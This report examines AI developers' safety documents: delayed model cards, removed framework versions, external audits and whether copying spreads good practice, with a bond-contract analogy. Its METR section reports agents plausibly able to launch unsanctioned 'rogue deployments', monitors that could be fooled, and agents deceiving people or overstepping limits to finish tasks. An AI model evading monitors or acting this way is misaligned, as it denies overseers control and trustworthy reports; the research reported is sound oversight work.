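Comparing a model's release date with the publication date of its safety report is enough to reveal some broken promises. In July 2023, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release and before general availability. That August, 60 British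 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company denied the accusation.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that there would be no system card because the model was "not a frontier model". The White House promise of July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier. Whether it covered GPT-4.1 depends on whether that means the frontier when the promise was made, which GPT-4.1 exceeded, or the frontier when GPT-4.1 came out, by which time OpenAI already had stronger models.

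xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published the card on 20 August, six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results were not public at that point. The final version of xAI's safety framework came out on the same day as the card. In the draft from February, xAI had planned to update the policy within three months, and it took six.

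These cases are weaker evidence of decoupling than they first appear. Google and xAI said they had tested their models before release. If so, they did the work but failed to publish it, which is almost the opposite of publishing a policy and neglecting the work. But outsiders could not tell whether a company that published no results had tested its model. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also relied on categories, "experimental" and "frontier", that each company applied to its own model. A promise to publish a card for every important release is much weaker if the developer decides which releases are important.

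Documents can also disappear after publication. The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu looked for them, Anthropic had removed the first three from its website, so readers could not check the changes described in the changelog against the earlier texts.

### Checking practice from outside

An outsider can save each version of a framework, compare it with the next and note when promised documents appear. Zhu's study and the late cards show how much this can uncover. These comparisons can't show whether a company's staff ran a promised test properly or its managers acted on the result.

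The evidence of whether a developer follows its safety document is in internal records. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces the steps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Staff write one report on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and another on whether the safeguards are good enough. An advisory group assesses the remaining risk, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept it. A system card condenses this into a few paragraphs. An auditor with access could ask for both reports, check that they were finished before the model's release, and see whether the leaders followed the group's advice.

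In 2026 METR came closer to this kind of access than any previous outside group. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

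The report's findings on monitoring are the most relevant to decoupling. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and some could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a company can read their reasoning.

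Anthropic was running the monitors it said it had, but the exercise tested whether they achieved their purpose and found specific weaknesses that a system card could not have revealed. METR also gave little weight to tests of models in artificial scenarios, which fill many pages of system cards. It relied more on real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. In those incidents, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it.

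METR was assessing risk and did not set out to check whether each company had followed its own framework. Its access also depended on the companies' consent. Access was more limited at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days in the summer of 2026 investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

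The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic's head has promised to make this permanent. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside the companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control, so a company could not delete a finding merely because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would also say whether the missing details affect their conclusions.

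The companies that disclose least are also the least likely to grant access voluntarily. All four companies in METR's report agreed to take part and had at least published accounts of their framework revisions. xAI, which had published none, was not among them, though Elon Musk has expressed general support for embedded assessments.

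## Does copying spread good practice or preserve omissions?

Optimists expect copying between developers to spread a good section from the company that wrote it to all the others, while pessimists expect it to leave every company omitting the same subjects. Either result can occur in a very simple case.

### One good section among twelve developers

In a hypothetical example, twelve developers each publish a system card. Company A's card has a good section on the electricity the company used for training, and the other eleven don't mention electricity use. Before its next release, each company looks at all twelve cards and decides whether to include a section on it.

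| What each company does | Cards with the section afterwards |
|---|---|
| Copies nobody | 1 |
| Copies the best card on this subject | 12 |
| Does what most cards do | 0 |
| Copies the most prominent company | 12 if that is Company A, otherwise 0 |
| Copies a card picked at random | 1 on average |

Under the majority rule, even Company A drops its section, because eleven of the twelve cards lack one. With random copying, each company has a one-in-twelve chance of picking A's card, and the chance that nobody picks it is (11/12)¹², or about 35%. If the companies kept copying at random, the section would eventually either spread to every card or disappear, and it would be eleven times as likely to disappear.

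Copying the majority harms only practices that most developers have not yet adopted. If seven of the twelve cards had the section, the other five would add it by copying the majority. Each of METR's nine elements is in at least seven of the twelve real frameworks, so if developers copied the majority, all twelve frameworks would end up with all nine elements.

Real developers are also slower to delete their own work than the example assumes. Anthropic has kept its section on model welfare, though its rivals have largely ignored it. A rare section may stay rare for a long time before it disappears, if it ever does.

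### The argument that copying spreads good practice

The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. On most subjects, some developer already does good work.
2. Developers that copy choose the best example.
3. The work behind a section spreads along with its headings and wording.
4. A shared format lets readers compare developers and press the weaker ones to improve.

If all four are true, copying can raise the standard of every developer's documents without anyone inventing anything new.

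For disclosure, there is strong evidence that good examples already exist. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, scored 14 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses what it pays data workers. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed about 85% of the time before they discussed the rest. The average developer got 58 points and the best got 85. But on 96 of the indicators at least one developer got the point, so a company that matched the most open developer on each indicator would have scored 96. On 89 of them, more than one developer got the point.

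That figure makes copying look easier than it is. Some companies apparently earned points on data labour by stating that they used no human workers to create training data. A company that employs thousands of labellers can't copy that answer. The Index also gives points for disclosure, so a company that publishes low wages scores as well as one that publishes high wages.

Good examples are scarcer among safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

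Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a developer would get by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria. If one company scored 80% and 0% on them and another scored 10% and 40%, their overall scores would be 40% and 25%, but the peer ceiling would be 60%, the average of 80% and 40%. For the twelve real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%.

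| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling | Out of reach by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 25% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 46% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% | 53% |
| Analysis and evaluation (how much risk is too much) | 17% | 39% | 61% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 46% |

Copying could therefore triple the median score, but only if developers combined parts of several companies' frameworks. A developer that copied Anthropic's whole framework would score 34%. Combined parts may also fit together badly, because one company's safeguards may be designed for different thresholds from another's. Copying could not supply the remaining 46%, which no developer has written yet.

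### Do developers copy the best?

The argument that copying spreads good practice is weakest in assuming that companies copy the best example. Companies choosing investment banks tended to follow common choices and prominent firms, and AI developers have similarly failed to copy the best example in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive in charge of risk and gave Anthropic 75% for describing a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning something similar, and the other eight companies got nothing.

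This resembles the hypothetical case of one good section among twelve. Other high-risk industries have long had such roles, so developers would not need new science to create one. Governance has the largest gap between the median and the peer ceiling, 55 percentage points, even though it is the area of risk management where developers can borrow most from other industries. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had written, so they may have missed suitable executives whom the frameworks don't mention.

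*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, from 14 points for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. This 81-point gap suggests that companies copy one another's disclosures less than either optimists or pessimists assume.

The five companies in the study that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. A company with those incentives would try to keep up with its closest rivals rather than with IBM.

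Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, disclosed everything that OpenAI did except a policy on keeping and deleting users' data and a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws. It also disclosed things that OpenAI did not, so OpenAI could have raised its score by following Anthropic's example. IBM was the only company to score on six of the indicators. It is too early to say whether rivals will copy IBM, because the study came out in December 2025 and IBM had been near the average the year before.

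### Does the work spread with the form?

Developers can easily copy a heading, but not the measurements that belong under it. Hugging Face has a standard metadata field for a model's carbon emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found it in only 2,422 of more than two million entries on the site, or about one in 800. Fewer than 200 entries gave further details in the text, and many of the published figures were inconsistent or wrong. Model cards also tend to get shorter as they pass to downstream developers, and a company can copy a safety commitment without acting on it.

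The 2024 Transparency Index got a much better response to its own form. For the first Index, in 2023, researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked each developer to report on all 100 indicators, scored the reports, and spent several weeks discussing the answers with the companies. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this new information accounted for about half of their points.

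The two forms differ in who reads the answers. Nobody contacts a hobbyist on Hugging Face about an empty emissions field, but a developer that gave the Stanford researchers a vague answer lost a point and was told so. The comparison is rough, because the 14 developers had volunteered and had staff to write reports. Still, it suggests that a shared form produces real information mainly when someone checks the answers.

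### Does a common format help readers compare?

In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 21 studies of how documentation works in practice. They found only mixed evidence that documentation achieves its goals. They also describe a trade-off in using standard formats, which make documents consistent and help establish good habits but may miss details that matter for a particular system. A document tailored to one system can cover its specific risks but is harder to compare with others.

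For example, a company that makes a video generator and a company that makes a coding agent could use the same ten headings, so readers could easily find the section on misuse in both cards. But the video company should write about fake footage of real people, and the coding company about damage to a customer's files. A format that gave both risks equal space would waste half of that space in each card.

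Even cards for similar models are hard to compare if the companies ran different tests. Wan and colleagues found that developers often report test results with little explanation of the method. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory, so a reader can't tell whether the model with the higher score is more capable. The optimistic premise is more plausible when an outsider asks every company the same question, as the Index does, than when companies only use the same headings.

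### What the three Index averages measure

The average score on the Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding). The researchers changed their method in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and fall may not mean that good practice spread and then collapsed.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
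| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Source of information | Researchers' own search | Reports from all 14 | Reports from 7, researchers' search for 6 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, says the indicators changed for the first time in 2025. The researchers added new topics and made several indicators harder to satisfy. A company could therefore have published the same information and lost points, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not compare scores on the same scale.

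The researchers also scored xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and none got more than 32 points. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also dropped, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, and the researchers had to look for the missing information themselves.

Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power, electricity (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. But the averages are poor evidence of a general trend. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about AI, still cites the 17-point fall as a sign that companies have not improved. The rise in 2024 is just as hard to interpret, because much of it came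 from asking companies directly.

### The argument that copying preserves omissions

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Developers and readers judge whether a document is complete by comparing it with the usual format.
2. If the usual format leaves out a subject, they do not notice that it is missing.
3. A developer that departs from the format pays a price.

If these are true, later documents will probably omit a subject that the early ones left out, even if nobody decided it was unimportant.

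Safety frameworks offer some evidence that developers judge completeness against a common format. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The developers' frameworks mostly cover a few established categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every developer also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them.

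Neither subject is among METR's nine common elements. A new developer's safety document could include all nine, and look as complete as other developers' documents, without a plan for finding new kinds of danger. But developers may have left these gaps independently, because the work is difficult. There is no agreed method for estimating the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods of risk analysis may still be under development.

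Researchers notice what safety documents leave out, and several have spent years counting the omissions, but other readers are more easily satisfied. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Three quarters gave an estimate without mentioning its uncertainty or source, and only 5% explicitly called for more transparency or caution.

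More than half of the articles repeated the claim that a question to ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much energy as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, combined with a figure for searches that Google had published in 2009. The journalists wanted to know about energy, but most of them used a number that others were already using in place of the missing information, and their readers would not have known that anything was missing.

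### The bond clause that almost nobody understood

The best evidence that departing from a standard text can do harm comes from sovereign bonds, which governments sell to investors to borrow money. Lawyers usually write a new bond contract by adapting an old one. Nearly all these contracts contain a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), in which the government promises that the bond will rank equally with its other debts.

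In a company's debt contracts, the pari passu clause clearly means that creditors of equal rank get equal shares of what is left if the company goes bankrupt. But nobody can liquidate a country, and leading lawyers included the clause in government contracts even though they admitted that they did not know what it did there. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, 2010) found the clause in 93% of the unsecured government bonds in its sample from the 1960s and in more than 99% of those from 2000 onwards.

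In 2000 the clause proved dangerous. Peru had agreed on reduced payments with most of its creditors, but the investment fund Elliott Associates had refused. Elliott argued before a court in Brussels that equal ranking meant equal payment, so Peru could not pay the others without also paying Elliott. The court issued an order that put Peru's payments at risk, and Peru settled. If other courts agreed, few creditors would accept reduced payments in future, since those who refused could demand a share of any money paid to those who accepted.

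Most lawyers in the field thought the court had misread the clause, and they could have ruled out its reading with a few words. Yet according to Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012), the drafters of more than 90% of the contracts issued afterwards made no attempt to clarify it. The title comes from a lawyer quoted in the first chapter, whose firm had paid for software that let a junior colleague produce a standard contract in three and a half minutes. He explained that nobody could give minor details much attention.

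A New York court adopted a similar reading in 2011, in a case against Argentina, but governments were still slow to react. *Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) studied 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. Only three governments changed the core wording before October 2014. Others added a warning to investors or a note on what they thought the clause meant. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) reports that governments meanwhile issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected clause.

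Lawyers gave four main reasons for waiting:

- Investors like standard contracts, so the first government to change the wording might have to pay for it.
- A higher court might correct the mistake.
- New wording might imply that the old wording meant what the court had said, which would cast doubt on bonds already sold.
- The people who draft a bond have usually moved on by the time a government defaults.

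The delay ended after leading lawyers and officials discussed a common solution at several meetings in October 2014. Gulati and Scott had helped organise one of the meetings to find out why the clause had not changed, and may have unintentionally contributed to the change. The same month, the board of the International Monetary Fund endorsed a version that expressly excluded the courts' reading, according to its *Third Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2017). The oldest form of the clause, which mentions ranking but not payment, rose from 22.6% of offerings in 2011 to 69.4% in 2016.

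The IMF's board had also endorsed a stronger clause that lets a large majority of creditors bind the rest. The IMF's *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019) describes the clause as the market standard, used in about 88% of bonds by value since October 2014. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) found a similar pattern in company contracts, where standard terms changed widely after events that signalled to lawyers that others were likely to revise theirs too.

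### Was it blind copying?

Weidemaier and colleagues doubted that the lawyers were copying without thinking. The clause's wording had begun to vary in the 1990s, years before the Brussels case, and the newer versions often made Elliott's reading more plausible. The researchers thought lawyers were adapting the text to suit creditors.

Choi and colleagues later concluded that most of the variation was accidental, and the evidence favours that explanation. Once governments could coordinate, they converged on the oldest version of the clause, and twelve even removed wording that had given them better protection against creditors like Elliott. Governments that had chosen their wording carefully would probably have kept their different versions or corrected only the one that the court had misread. Whether or not the variation was accidental, lawyers adjusted the clause for years without fixing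 its main weakness, so frequent revision does not guarantee that a document's worst gap will be addressed.

Other harmful wording has survived in these contracts. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) found seventeen kinds in a sample of government bonds. Some were mistakes that later contracts repeated, while others looked like deliberate changes by governments' lawyers to gain an advantage in a future default. A flaw that many contracts share may therefore have been introduced on purpose.

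Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, questions how much anyone should generalise from a single clause. Other markets have corrected their standard contracts faster. In the American grain trade, arbitrators who find a rule unclear can recommend that the trade association's rules committee revise it, and the committee usually does. Bernstein also argues that reluctance to change a common term can be rational, because the other side may take a proposed change as a sign that the proposer expects a dispute. A developer may likewise worry that a new section on some risk will make its model look more dangerous than its rivals'.

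### Where the comparison with bonds fails

The bond studies show that people can be slow to correct a standard text that contains a bad passage, such as the *pari passu* clause, which everyone included. They do not directly show that people fail to add a useful passage that everyone leaves out.

Changing the wording also carries different risks for bond contracts and system cards. A bond contract is enforceable, and new wording can affect the value of billions of dollars in older bonds. A new section on electricity in a system card would not change the meaning of last year's card, though a journalist might ask why last year's card had no such section. Safety frameworks are closer to contracts now that California can fine large developers for breaking them, so developers have a reason to avoid unusual promises.

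Safety documents also change much faster. Fourteen years passed between the Brussels ruling and the meetings that led to a general correction of the clause. Harmful manipulation became a common heading in only about a year. Adding a section is evidently easy when a developer wants to.

Finally, the bond lawyers did not know what their clause meant, but a developer can find out how much electricity it used or what it pays its data workers. If the card omits this information, the company has probably chosen not to collect or publish it. The bond case is therefore a better guide to subjects that developers do not yet understand, such as how to look for unknown risks, than to facts in their own accounts.

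### Shared incentives as another explanation

The history of environmental reporting is hard to reconcile with the idea that early formats make omissions permanent. If developers kept the format they inherited, they would keep its good sections as well as its gaps. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Before 2019, no developer directly reported energy use or emissions. The share that did so reached 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. By early 2025, most developers were not releasing enough information for outsiders to make even a rough estimate.

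People use the less transparent models most. Luccioni and colleagues looked at traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models with environmental data reported by their developers accounted for 2% of use. Another 14% went to models whose environmental impact outsiders could estimate, and 84% went to models with no usable environmental information.

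These developers had earlier reports to imitate, and Hugging Face offered a standard field for emissions and software to estimate them. Luccioni and colleagues connect the decline in reporting with the growth of commercial models with little public disclosure after ChatGPT launched. One employee Reuel and colleagues interviewed also blamed the fear of looking bad.

Google's documents fit this explanation. The company reported emissions of about 1,250 tons for training its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial product, gave no emissions figure. Google knew how to write an emissions section, so an inherited format can't explain the omission.

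A company's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on training data, computing power and other inputs. A bank that buys an AI system may ask where the training data came from, while someone using a free chatbot rarely will. But the group is so small that IBM's very high score has a large effect on its average, and Amazon, another member, ranked only in the middle overall.

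Incentives explain the decline better than an inherited format does, but copying may still have contributed. Even at the peak in 2022, nine out of ten notable models came without direct environmental figures, so developers that followed the majority would have dropped the section, as in the invented case. A company's incentives also depend on its rivals, because it is easier to leave out emissions when every leading competitor does the same and nobody will single the company out.

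A researcher would have to follow individual developers to separate the two explanations. If incentives were the whole cause, a company would stop reporting when its own business changed, for example when it began to sell access to a model, whatever its rivals published. If copying mattered too, companies would also stop soon after prominent rivals did, even companies with little to hide. Yearly totals can't separate these effects, because ChatGPT brought fiercer competition and a famous example of secrecy at the same time.

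The remedy depends on why developers leave a subject out. If they are following one another, a better template or a meeting like those of October 2014 might be enough. Most governments had nothing to gain from the faulty bond clause, so they could drop it once they knew that others would. But developers do benefit from saying nothing about electricity or pay, so many would leave those headings empty in a new template. They would lose less by publishing if their rivals had to publish at the same time, and a law, unlike a template, can require that.
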